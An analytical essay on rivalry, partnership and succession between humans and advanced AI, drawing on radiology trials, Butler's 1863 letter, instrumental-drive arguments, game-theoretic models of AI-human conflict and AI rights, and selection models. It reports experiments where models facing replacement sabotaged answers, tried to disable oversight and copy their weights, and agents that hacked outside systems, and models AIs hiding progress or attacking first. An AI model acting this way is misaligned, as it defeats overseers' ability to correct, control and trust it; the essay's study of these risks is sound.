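# Rivals, Partners or Successors: Accounts of How Humans and Advanced Machines Will Relate

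## Three accounts of how humans and advanced machines will relate

Writers have argued since the 1860s about how humans will live with machines more capable than themselves. In that decade, as Taylor and Dorin show in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), the first readers of Darwin began applying his theory to machinery. Today the machines are mostly artificial intelligence (AI) systems, programs that do work that once required a human mind, such as reading a scan or writing software. Most views of how humans and these machines will relate fall under three accounts.

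In the rivalry account, humans and machines want the same scarce resources or powers, so one side's gain is the other's loss. A machine "wants" electricity in this sense if it reliably acts to get more of it, even if it has no feelings. In the complementarity account, humans and machines achieve more together than either does alone, because each adds something the other lacks or provides less efficiently. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) gives a typical version, in which people and AI systems pursue shared goals and make up for each other's weaknesses. In the succession account, machines replace humans as the leading form of intelligence, whether or not humans survive.

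The three accounts differ on three questions: whether the two sides want the same scarce things, whether humans keep adding something that machines or their owners need or value, and whether it matters who inherits the future. Two sides that want the same things can still be partners. An employer and a trade union want the same money, yet produce more together than apart. *Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) even defines cooperation as parties with conflicting goals acting to reduce the interference between those goals, whereas competitors exploit it. The second question probably matters more than the first, because a party with nothing to offer has little to bargain with. Unlike the first two, the third question is about value, so no experiment will answer it, and a person can be certain that machines will take over without knowing whether to mind.

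### One hospital, three readings

Suppose a hospital buys a better diagnostic system every few years. The first sorts mammograms by risk, a later one drafts reports, and eventually one reads routine scans without a doctor. The early stages already exist, and Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the evidence on them. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard double reading. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and the reading workload was 44% lower. In a trial on written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. In a colonoscopy study, the rate at which doctors working without AI detected adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4%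 to 22.4% after AI became routine.

An advocate of complementarity sees doctors finding more cancers with a little over half the reading, which leaves them more time for difficult cases. In this view, the doctor is a partner who examines the patient, judges what the scan leaves unclear and takes responsibility for the decision. Employment has been consistent with this view so far. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5% growth in radiology jobs from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

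*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) sets a stricter test, counting a case as complementarity only if the assisted human makes smaller errors than both the human alone and the AI alone. The GPT-4 trial does not meet the second condition. MASAI did not test it, because neither of its two groups had AI reading the images by itself. The best evidence here therefore shows that doctors do better with AI than without it, but not that they do better than AI alone.

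Someone who reads the hospital as a case of rivalry sees the 44% as a saving on wages. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the head of New York's public hospital system told a conference that its hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulation permitted, with major savings. On this reading, doctors compete with the machine for work, and licensing law is a large part of their protection. But the conflict is between the hospital, which wants savings, and the doctors, who want income. The diagnostic system does not act to get either. Lorente and colleagues make the same point with a self-driving car, which assists its passenger while competing with a taxi driver for the fare. A good deal of present-day rivalry "with machines" is rivalry between people, some of whom own machines. Full rivalry between humans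 and machines would require systems that pursue resources for themselves.

The succession reading extrapolates from two findings. The model alone beat doctors who had access to it, and doctors' unaided skill slipped once they had help. If both trends continue, the doctor will at first only approve the machine's diagnoses and later only watch. But the first finding comes from a single trial on written cases, and the second from a single before-and-after comparison in which other things may have changed too. Succession also requires the same shift in research, business and government, because a hospital where machines make every diagnosis still has human owners, regulators and patients.

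*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) sets out a structured disagreement among radiologists about their job in 2035. The Iranian news agency Mehr News reports, in *Forecasting the Future of Radiologists with Artificial Intelligence*, that all three scenarios assume AI will handle routine studies more independently, humans will keep clinical responsibility, and radiologists will spend more of their time on complex cases. The scenarios differ on how many radiologists there will be and on their job security, pay and standing. Korchi's scenario, the hopeful one, depends on demand for imaging growing faster than each radiologist's output. If reading takes 44% less work, as in MASAI, the same staff can read about 1.8 times as many mammograms, so screening would have to grow by nearly 80% to keep them all as busy with reading as before. Other duties could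 also fill the gap.

The 44% saving could have been larger or smaller. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the operator sets the saving by choosing the threshold at which the system passes a scan to a human reader. Someone at the hospital therefore decides some of what happens to the doctors.

### Butler's letter of 1863

*Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter of a few pages, contains all three accounts. The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed it on 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old Englishman then working in the colony and later a well-known novelist. He had read *The Origin of Species* soon after arriving, and in 1862 he had published a dialogue for and against Darwin in the same paper, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts.

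Butler plainly states the succession account. He observes that machinery had developed from the simple lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, a giant steamship of the day, far faster than plants and animals ever had. He proposes that usefulness to humans shapes machines as natural selection shapes living things. The watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks extinct. He then asks what creature will succeed man as the dominant one on earth, and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" by giving machines a power of self-regulation that will serve them as intellect has served us.

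The letter then turns to complementarity, and he predicts that the successors will be kind. Man will be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Machines will need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young, so they will look after people as people look after the livestock they need.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, Butler contradicts himself about how long machines will depend on people. He writes that the breeding of machines "will remain always in our hands", but a few sentences later allows that they may develop reproductive organs of their own, since "man's interest lies in that direction". If the second statement is right, the kindness is temporary, and human self-interest will shorten it. Second, dependence doesn't guarantee kindness. A machine that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and useful, but not necessarily to treat them well.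 Butler's own list of well-treated animals includes sheep, which people eat, and he has to add that machines cannot eat us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) takes his sentence about kindness as its epigraph, puts the idea into an evolutionary model and arrives at what it calls "a more conditional answer".

The letter ends by treating machines as rivals. Butler argues that machines gain ground daily and more people spend their lives tending them, so "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them", with no machine spared. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he replies that the impossibility proves humans are already enslaved, so no objection could count against his thesis. The call for war is not entirely serious, since the letter also looks forward to the courtship of steam engines.

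Butler did not settle on one view. Taylor and Dorin also describe a second letter, from 1865, in which machines are extensions of the human body and improve the species, and the novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which they are parasites that feed on the human preference for material comfort. The 1865 version is harder to fit into the three accounts, because rivalry, partnership and succession all require two parties, and a machine that is a kind of limb is part of the human.

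### Forecasts, evaluations and recommendations

Each account can be a forecast of what will happen, an evaluation of whether it would be good, or a recommendation about what to do. Butler makes all three kinds of claim in his letter to The Press without marking where he moves from one to the next. He forecasts that machines will hold supremacy. He evaluates this favourably, at least on the surface, saying that the machines will surpass us in self-control and that domesticated man will "probably" be better off than he is now. But he recommends destroying every machine.

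Butler's evaluations, taken at face value, count against his recommendation of war. To justify war, he needs a further premise, either that the machines' kindness will not last or that human rule is worth keeping even if people would live better without it. He argues for neither, though his appeal to every "well-wisher of his species" suggests the second.

Later disputes have the same gaps. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. The first expects that whoever builds sufficiently advanced AI first will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The second expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence (an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) and to suffer extinction or permanent disempowerment. The third expects AI to take over many human tasks without upending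 civilisation. These are all forecasts, and they leave open whether the outcomes would be good. Most people who expect machines to take over are alarmed, but some are successionists, who think it would be good for machines to succeed humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton are the best-known examples. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes such ideas as gaining momentum, with supporters ranging from writers who explicitly oppose human suffering and destruction to the founders of "Way of the Future", a church devoted to worshipping an AI godhead. An alarmed forecaster and a successionist may predict the same events for the next century and disagree only about whether they are good, so better evidence about AI would not bring them closer.

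Many arguments confuse the three kinds of claim. "It is inevitable, so there is no point in resisting" moves from a forecast to a recommendation, even though the pace and terms may still be open. "It would be monstrous, so it will not happen" moves from an evaluation to a forecast. The New York hospital chief made a claim about what AI could do under different rules, but listeners could easily mistake it for a prediction or a case for changing the rules. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would soon replace radiologists, but the number of US radiologists grew instead. Semafor credits collaboration with AI for the growth, though the headcount alone cannot separate that from other reasons for wanting more scans. Either way, the growth is evidence against Hinton's timing, but it is little evidence about whether replacement will come later and none about whether it would be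 good for patients.

### Accounts that follow one another

The accounts need not describe the same period. In Butler's account, machines' kindness to humans lasts until machines can reproduce. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who proposed a "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960, expected the partnership to last for an interim period before machines did the thinking alone.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* specifies when there can be an interim period in which a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. As the system's capability grows, it can cross two thresholds. Past the augmentation threshold, a person does better with the system than without it, even allowing for misuse of its advice. Past the automation threshold, the system does better alone than with the person. This complementarity is possible if and only if the augmentation threshold comes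 first. How long the period lasts depends on how far the system's information overlaps with the person's. With little overlap, the pair does best at every level of capability up to the automation threshold. As the overlap grows, the period shrinks from both ends and can disappear entirely.

The framework concerns the accuracy of judgements, so it leaves out cost, law and preference as reasons for keeping a person involved. It suggests that different activities reach its thresholds at different times. Sorting mammograms could be past the second threshold while telling a patient what the scan means has not reached the first. Rivalry can come at any point, since doctors and hospitals may fight over fees during the partnership or after it. Evidence of partnership now, such as this year's demand for radiologists, does not conflict with a forecast of succession in 2060, because the two concern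 different times.

The table sets out what each account implies if it holds. Every entry is a claim to be tested.

| Account | Claim about work | Claim about control | Claim about purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Each task a machine gains costs some person income; people keep the work they can defend by law or price | Power goes to whoever holds the scarce resources, so giving up control is dangerous | Protecting human interests comes before other aims |
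| Complementarity | People keep productive work, though the tasks change | Sharing control is stable for as long as each side needs the other | People go on finding purpose in being useful |
| Succession | Human work stops mattering to what the economy produces | Control passes to machines, by force, by drift or by consent | People must find purpose without being needed, or take it from having made their successors |

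## Rivalry over resources and power: when conflict pays and when trade does

The hospital's diagnostic system did not pursue resources for itself. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gives a reason to expect that more advanced systems will. If a system with a harmless goal, such as winning at chess, planned well enough, it would work out that more computing power would help it win, that it could not win once switched off, and that it would win less often if given another goal. It would therefore have a reason to acquire resources, resist shutdown and protect its goal from change, even though nobody asked it to. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name instrumental convergence, meaning that very different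 final goals make the same intermediate steps useful.

Rivalry can follow without any malice. A machine that searches for prime numbers and a city that needs heating may both want the same power station. (Selection among machines could favour the same tendencies even if no machine planned anything.)

The argument covers almost any goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives two exceptions, a system that aims to use as few resources as possible and one that aims to be as unintelligent as possible. The strength of the drives depends on how much extra resources help with the goal. A system that has to book one flight would gain too little from another data centre to make getting one worth the trouble. The drives should be strongest in systems with goals they can always pursue further, such as finding primes or making money.

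Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, is more dismissive. It describes Omohundro as claiming that a system's goals will always justify the means. That claim would be too strong, since designers can build limits on the means into the goal. But Omohundro's "unless" allows for this, so the post and Omohundro actually disagree about how hard the drives are to counteract.

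*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites two experiments in which researchers told versions of the language models Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models put subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight, and tried to copy what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. The researchers had arranged the situations so that these steps would serve the model's goal. The experiments show that models can reason from a goal to self-preservation, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

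In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, during tests, some of their agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into outside organisations' computers without authorisation. These incidents show that a system can pursue a task by means its owners and other people would forbid, which is already a conflict of aims, but not that the agents had lasting goals of their own or considered whether to fight humans or stay at peace with them.

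### Humans and gorillas

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. He compares humans in that world to gorillas among humans. According to Campanella (2024), the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise by chance to the human line about ten million years ago. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. Gorillas have since lost forest to people who mostly had nothing against them but did not need them the way they needed Butler's horses and dogs.

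The comparison with gorillas is weak because they had no influence over what humans would want, whereas people decide which machines to build and how to train them, even if nobody yet knows how to give a system exactly the intended goals. Russell himself relies on this difference when he proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective and therefore defer to people.

Gorillas also had nothing to bargain with, since they could not offer humans a useful service, threaten anything humans valued or keep an agreement. Humans, by contrast, own the power stations and chip factories that machines would need, and could wreck them. A large gap in ability may eventually leave humans in the gorillas' position, but the comparison is a poor guide to the period in which the gap is opening, when both sides still have something to offer and to lose.

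### When a side prefers to fight

Suppose humans and machines dispute a prize worth 100, and the machines get 45 if both sides stay at peace. The machines do better by fighting if their chance of winning times the prize, minus their losses from fighting, exceeds 45. With a 60% chance of winning and losses of 20, fighting is worth 60 − 20 = 40, so they prefer peace. With the same goals but a 95% chance of winning and losses of 5, fighting is worth 95 − 5 = 90, so they prefer to fight.

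But the 45 can change. Suppose fighting would also cost the humans 5. Their 5% chance of winning is worth 5, so they expect to gain nothing from a war, and both sides would gain from a deal that gave the machines, say, 95. The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their costs added together, here 10. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each expects 40% of the original total from fighting, so any division that gives each side more than 40% is better for both than war.

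A strong machine can get most of what it wants without fighting. Most people would call a peace that left humans with 5% of the resources a defeat.

If some deal always beats war, it is puzzling that wars happen at all. Baliga and Sjostrom, reviewing research on bargaining and war, point out that the balance of power and contested territory are not enough to explain a war. A full explanation must also include why the parties failed to settle. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, offers two main answers. The sides may disagree about who would win, because each knows its own strength and has a reason to exaggerate it. Or they may find a deal that suits both but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

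Fearon also considers indivisible prizes as a cause of war, though he finds this explanation less convincing. An AI system and its owner would have plenty to bargain over even if the system's survival were at stake, because the owner can pause the system, store it or give it fewer chips. Survival only looks indivisible because the system is either running or not. Powell (2006) argues that deals better than war exist even when the prize is indivisible, but that the two sides have trouble committing to them.

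### Promises under shifting power

Commitment is hardest when one side is getting stronger. Suppose humans and machines have 100 units of resources to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would decide the division for both years, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting in either year. Humans have an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance next year, because the machines are improving.

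If humans fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. If they wait, the machines can get 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 by fighting next year and will accept no less, which leaves humans at most 30. Even if the machines hand over everything this year, humans get at most 130 in total, so they attack now.

Yet both sides would prefer a deal in which humans took all 100 this year and 60 next year. Humans would get 160 instead of 150, and the machines would get 40 instead of the 30 they can expect from a war now. The machines would promise this, but next year they could get 70 by fighting, so they would have no reason to settle for 40, and the humans know this in advance. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and Powell emphasises that only a large and rapid shift in power causes it. If the humans' chance of winning fell only to 60%, the machines could demand only 30 next year. Humans would then wait,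 because they could get up to 170 by doing so.

In this example, the humans start the war because they are losing ground. Machines that foresaw this would have reason to hide their progress or attack first. Salib and Goldstein call the situation a "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's alarm at the growth of Athens.

A bargain can itself cause the shift in power. Wikisum, a site of research summaries, takes from Fearon the point that states cannot credibly promise to use what they gain in a bargain only for peaceful purposes. If people pay a machine in computing power, the machine can use it to become more capable. Trade meant to keep the peace can therefore also create a reason for preventive war.

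### A game without rights

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, ask whether law could change these incentives. They consider AIs whose goals conflict with people's, and which can reason strategically and have "moderate" power. Such AIs are too capable for people to control reliably, but not capable enough to fight humanity without risk.

Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. The developer may retrain or delete it and usually has a commercial reason to, since a system that shares 80% of its developer's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40%. If the AI resists, the state will support the developer, so the AI has to plan for a conflict with humans in general even though only one company wants to delete it.

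In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. An attack by humans can include shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The table gives the humans' payoff first and the AIs' second.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking back and 0 by ignoring them. If the AIs ignore the humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Whatever the AIs do, humans do better by attacking, and the same holds for the AIs. Mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Each side ends up with 1,000, when each would have had 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

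The argument depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if a successful surprise attack yields more than living side by side. If it yields less, because the fighting would ruin too much, leaving each other alone is already an equilibrium under existing law. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games could describe the situation, and they choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That makes it a good test for a remedy, but it isn't evidence that humans and AIs will be in one, so the claim that conflict is the default remains a plausible assumption.

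Threats of punishment do not help in this game, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right against deletion helps only under some payoffs. Salib and Goldstein model a law under which humans still make AIs work for them but must treat them better. If the AIs obey, they get 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get from a war, and humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone.

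But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans cannot give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000, so the arrangement fails. This right also reduces humans' own share, so they are always tempted to withdraw it.

### Adding contracts and property

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights that create wealth instead of transferring it. AIs would be able to make enforceable contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Corporations, which are not human either, already have these rights.

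A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. A court could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If either party broke the agreement, the court could order it to pay damages, and the two could then trade again.

In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. The game then looks like this, again with the humans' payoff first.

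| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans trade | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Trade is now an equilibrium, but mutual attack remains one, since a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. Each side wants to cooperate only if it trusts the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, while people could still dominate AIs. Giving up that advantage would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions because people would be sacrificing something valuable.

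They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and conflict found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This evidence supports the general idea that trade discourages conflict, but all of it concerns groups of humans, who could not copy themselves or expect to stop needing the other side.

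In their arithmetic for repeated trade, Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value of gains that come later or may never come. They write that including it would generally just mean more trades. But with discounting, even an endless series of trades has a limited value. If the first trade is worth 3 and each later one is worth 0.1% less than the one before, the whole series is worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and no number of trades will reach 5,000. Reaching it would take a discount below 0.06% per trade, which may not be hard to achieve, since humans and AIs could make a great many trades in a day. Still, a side that is impatient or expects trade to end soon may prefer to attack, however many trades are on offer.

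The model also ends after a successful attack, with a fixed reward of 5,000, although a victorious AI could go on using what it had seized for centuries. Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on how the AI's future with human trading partners compares with its future owning everything humans now own.

Trade can keep the peace while power shifts, but only if the gains from trade are large compared with the shift and the declining side gets a good part of them. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade escapes the Thucydides Trap because it creates wealth. But creating wealth isn't enough, because peace also created more wealth than war in the two-year example, and humans attacked anyway. Suppose trade increases what the two sides can divide next year, and a war would destroy that increase. If humans receive all of the increase, along with the other savings from avoiding war, they prefer to wait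 once the increase exceeds 20. If the two sides split next year's gains from peace equally, the increase has to exceed 60.

### Conditions and objections

Salib and Goldstein accept that the scheme fails for a sufficiently powerful AI. An AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses or risk, or that wanted nothing people had, would have no reason to trade. The gains from trade shrink as human labour loses value. They also depend on which resource the AI is short of. An AI short of computer chips can hire people to save computing time, because people do not need chips to survive. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy might take all of it and, in the article's words, "let humans starve in the dark".

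For trade to prevent conflict, it must also have no known end. If both sides know which trade will be the last, each has a reason to attack before it, and so a reason to attack before the other does. A widely shared forecast that AIs will stop needing people in 2045 could lead to conflict well before then.

One objection to giving AIs rights is that they could become rich and use the money to arm themselves. Salib and Goldstein reply that moderately powerful AIs would attack anyway if they had no rights, so at worst the rights postpone the war. The delay does harm only if it lets the AIs become so strong that they risk nothing by fighting. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would bar AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. AIs would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves, and regulators could make them disclose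 how they use their computing power. People could also keep war risky for AIs with an off-switch that works only some of the time, or with a system that would cripple chip production in an emergency.

The reply depends on the claim that war would come anyway. If people can control such AIs by technical means, or refuse to build them, then granting rights gives up control for little benefit. Salib and Goldstein say that a ban on building such systems until they can be made safe might be wise, but they doubt that governments would manage it. They therefore propose rights for a world in which better options have failed, which is where the case for rights is strongest.

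*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) warns that treating AIs as people's moral equals would greatly increase the risks, because deleting one would count as murder and even a safety test might violate its rights. Much of this does not apply to Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which covers fewer rights and does not depend on whether machines have moral claims. But their proposal requires some protection from deletion, because if an owner could delete an AI at will, any contract the owner offered it would amount to a threat.

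*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that due process can reconcile AI rights with the power to shut systems down. This could work for a danger that develops over months. If an AI could copy itself to other computers within minutes, the hearing would have to come after the shutdown.

It is also unclear why AIs would respect the arrangement once they had their rights. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes a social contract with AIs, answers that AIs would need it for protection from one another as well as from humans. This gives AIs a reason to want some system of law, but not necessarily one that includes people, just as states have often kept treaties with one another while conquering peoples outside them.

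Salib and Goldstein answer the worry that people could never take AIs' rights back by saying that people would readily unite to override those rights after a frightening attack. But if people would cancel the rights so easily, AIs have less reason to rely on them, and the scheme works only if AIs rely on them. A rule that took rights only from the AIs responsible for an attack might address both concerns, provided that courts could identify those AIs and the public accepted the distinction.

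Another difficulty is that the model treats "humans" and "AIs" as single players. Salib and Goldstein cite early modern Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the property of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, to show that contracts are of little value without protection from violence. The case also shows that gains from trade may fail to protect the weaker party. Portugal as a whole lost by ruining its merchants, but the Inquisition kept what it took, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it. Similarly, an AI company that deletes a system to save money keeps the savings while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. A faction of AIs could also profit from attacking people even if most AIs would rather trade.

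## Natural selection among machines and their dependence on people

In Salib and Goldstein's account, AIs weigh attacking people against trading with them. Natural selection could set machines against people without such reasoning, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without planning to. Selection requires a population in which members differ, copies inherit the differences, and some kinds leave more copies than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects AI systems to meet these conditions because companies will give their systems different goals and limits, companies with weaker designs will copy stronger ones, and the designs that do most for their owners will spread.

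He also expects selfish traits, meaning traits that help a system persist and multiply with little regard for people, to spread even if nobody wants selfish machines. Suppose one company tells its marketing agent not to break the law, and a less careful rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has all the first one's options, plus any illegal ones it can hide. The two usually perform alike, but occasionally the second can profit from an offence that nobody would detect. The rival then earns more and expands, and other firms copy its agent. The same process could spread the ability to mislead overseers or to become hard to switch off. Meanwhile, companies that keep checking their agents' work pay for checks that mostly find nothing, so competition pushes them to stop.

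However, the extra options are an advantage only if using them is profitable. An owner whose agent breaks the law can be fined and lose customers, and some buyers will pay more for an agent they can trust. How far selfishness spreads therefore depends on how well people detect and punish it, which will vary between industries and countries.

### When developers choose what to copy

AI systems mostly do not reproduce on their own. Developers decide which ones to train, copy and retire, so the process may be closer to domestication than to natural selection. Mohseni (2026) takes this comparison from Boudry and Friederich (2025) in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*.

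Hendrycks thinks that competition will leave developers little choice. A developer who turns down a profitable but ruthless design falls behind one who accepts it. Developers' good intentions would decide the outcome if a single trustworthy company dominated the market, but he considers this highly improbable. Developers would also have less influence once AI systems did most of the work of designing new ones.

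Breeders can produce traits they did not want. People who bred dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Developers select systems for test results and sales, and may also get traits they did not select for. The objection is right that human choices shape the process, but whether those choices favour systems that benefit people depends on what developers reward and which traits they can see.

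Mohseni gives a condition under which misaligned AI systems outcompete aligned ones. Suppose that variants of a system spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and that an aligned variant leaves 10% of its resources to people while a misaligned one leaves nothing. Developers, customers or inspectors catch some of the misaligned variants and take away some of their resources. The misaligned variants outcompete the aligned ones if and only if their expected loss is below 10%. If inspectors catch half of them and take 30% of their resources, the expected loss is 15%, and the aligned variants spread faster. If inspectors catch only 30% of them and take the same share, the expected loss is 9%, and the misaligned variants spread faster.

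The danger is greater if AI systems do the inspecting, because misaligned inspectors may let misaligned systems pass. If honest inspectors catch 50% of misaligned systems and the penalty is still 30%, misaligned variants die out if they start below a third of the population and take over if they start above it.

### Lineages, shocks and rescue

Butler thought machines would need people and would therefore be kind to them. Lo and Zhao ask whether selection would favour such kindness. Their unit is the AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model. Instances with the same inherited behaviour, such as the copies in one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year.

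In each generation, an instance acts in one of two ways. A self-directed instance spends all the resources it earns on creating more instances, while an aligned instance spends some of them on a service to people, such as public health or maintaining infrastructure. "Aligned" here describes only how an instance uses its resources, not its goals.

Dependence on people is not enough to make alignment spread. If aligned instances make humanity richer or more numerous, every lineage that people support benefits, including those that contributed nothing. Only the aligned instances are held back by the effort of helping, so selection works against them. For alignment to spread, people must give aligned instances something that they do not give the others.

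In the model, the instances of a lineage share software, chips and power supplies, so a single fault can disable them all at once. People then decide which instances to restore, and they may prefer those that helped them. Alignment therefore puts a lineage at a slight disadvantage in each normal generation but improves its chances of being restored after a shock.

Selection can favour this insurance because growth compounds. A lineage that doubles fifty times and then loses everything leaves no descendants, even though its average growth was high. Over many generations, the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth outnumbers the others, and heavy losses lower that average sharply.

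The model uses these quantities, with some of Lo and Zhao's notation simplified.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Probability of a shock in any one generation |
| m | New instances that a self-directed instance can pay for in a normal generation |
| c | Cost of alignment, as a fraction of m |
| s | Targeting accuracy: the probability that people help an aligned instance. They help a self-directed one with probability 1 − s |
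| r | The difference between those two probabilities, 2s − 1 |
| B | Reward for a helped instance in a normal generation, as a fraction of m |
| H | Human restoration capacity: instances that continue after a shock for each one people help |
| A | The lineage's own restoration capacity: instances that continue after a shock, for each one before it, without human help |
| f | Aligned share that selection favours, from 0 to 1 |

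An instance leaves the following number of instances on average.

| | After a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | sH + A | m(1 − c + sB) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s)H + A | m(1 + (1 − s)B) |

For any mix of the two behaviours, the growth rate is p times the logarithm of the mix's average after a shock, plus 1 − p times the logarithm of its average in a normal generation. If targeting is better than chance (s above 0.5) and rB is less than c, the mix that grows fastest has the aligned share

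f = p(1 + (1 − s)B)/(c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(A/H)/r

A result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 as 1. The first term, the hedge, is the value of alignment as insurance. It rises when shocks are more frequent and falls when alignment is more burdensome. The second term, leakage, reflects the help that people give self-directed instances by mistake. An instance that might get rescued anyway has less reason to be aligned. The third term, substitution, reflects a lineage's ability to restore itself, which makes human rescue less valuable to it.

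If people help aligned and unaligned instances equally (s = 0.5), selection favours no alignment. If they target aligned instances better than chance and rB is at least c, selection favours full alignment, because an aligned instance then earns enough extra reward in normal generations to cover the cost of alignment and still has the better chance of rescue after a shock. Lo and Zhao compare this rule to Hamilton's rule in biology, by which animals evolve to help relatives when the benefit, multiplied by how closely they are related, exceeds the cost.

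### An example with numbers

Suppose shocks come in 2% of generations, alignment takes 10% of an instance's resources, and people's targeting accuracy is 0.9, so r is 0.8. Suppose also that people give no rewards in normal times and that the machines cannot restore themselves. These numbers are only illustrative.

The hedge is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, and leakage is 0.98 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.1225. Selection therefore favours an aligned share of 0.2 − 0.1225 = 0.0775, or 7.75% of instances. If each rescue saves one instance (H = 1), a lineage with this share keeps 16.2% of its instances after a shock, compared with 10% if it were entirely self-directed, but grows just under 0.8% less in normal generations. A larger aligned share would save more instances, but shocks are too rare for this to make up for the slower growth.

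This small share falls to zero if the machines' own restoration capacity reaches about 6.3% of the human capacity, or if targeting accuracy drops to about 0.855. Even with perfect targeting, the share would be 0.2, and machines with about a fifth of the human restoration capacity would still gain nothing by aligning. Rewards have a much stronger effect, and selection would favour full alignment if people gave each helped instance a reward worth 12.5% of its normal yield.

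### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage can lose its incentive to align by investing in its own recovery. In the example, each 1% of resources spent on alignment adds rescue worth 8% of the human capacity. If spending the same 1% on automatic recovery would restore more, selection favors lineages that spend nothing on alignment. The change is abrupt because a lineage does best by putting everything into whichever protection restores more for the same resources. Ordinary engineering could cause this change, since companies want their systems to recover quickly and without staff. A backup counts as human help if a person has to switch it on, and otherwise as the machines' own recovery.

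Growth in the number of machines can have the same effect. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance gets less of their help as the AI population grows. Suppose the machines' own capacity starts at 1% of the human capacity per instance. Once there are a little over six times as many instances, that ratio reaches 6.3% and the incentive is gone, even with no improvement in technology. The loss is permanent only if the machines can keep growing without human help.

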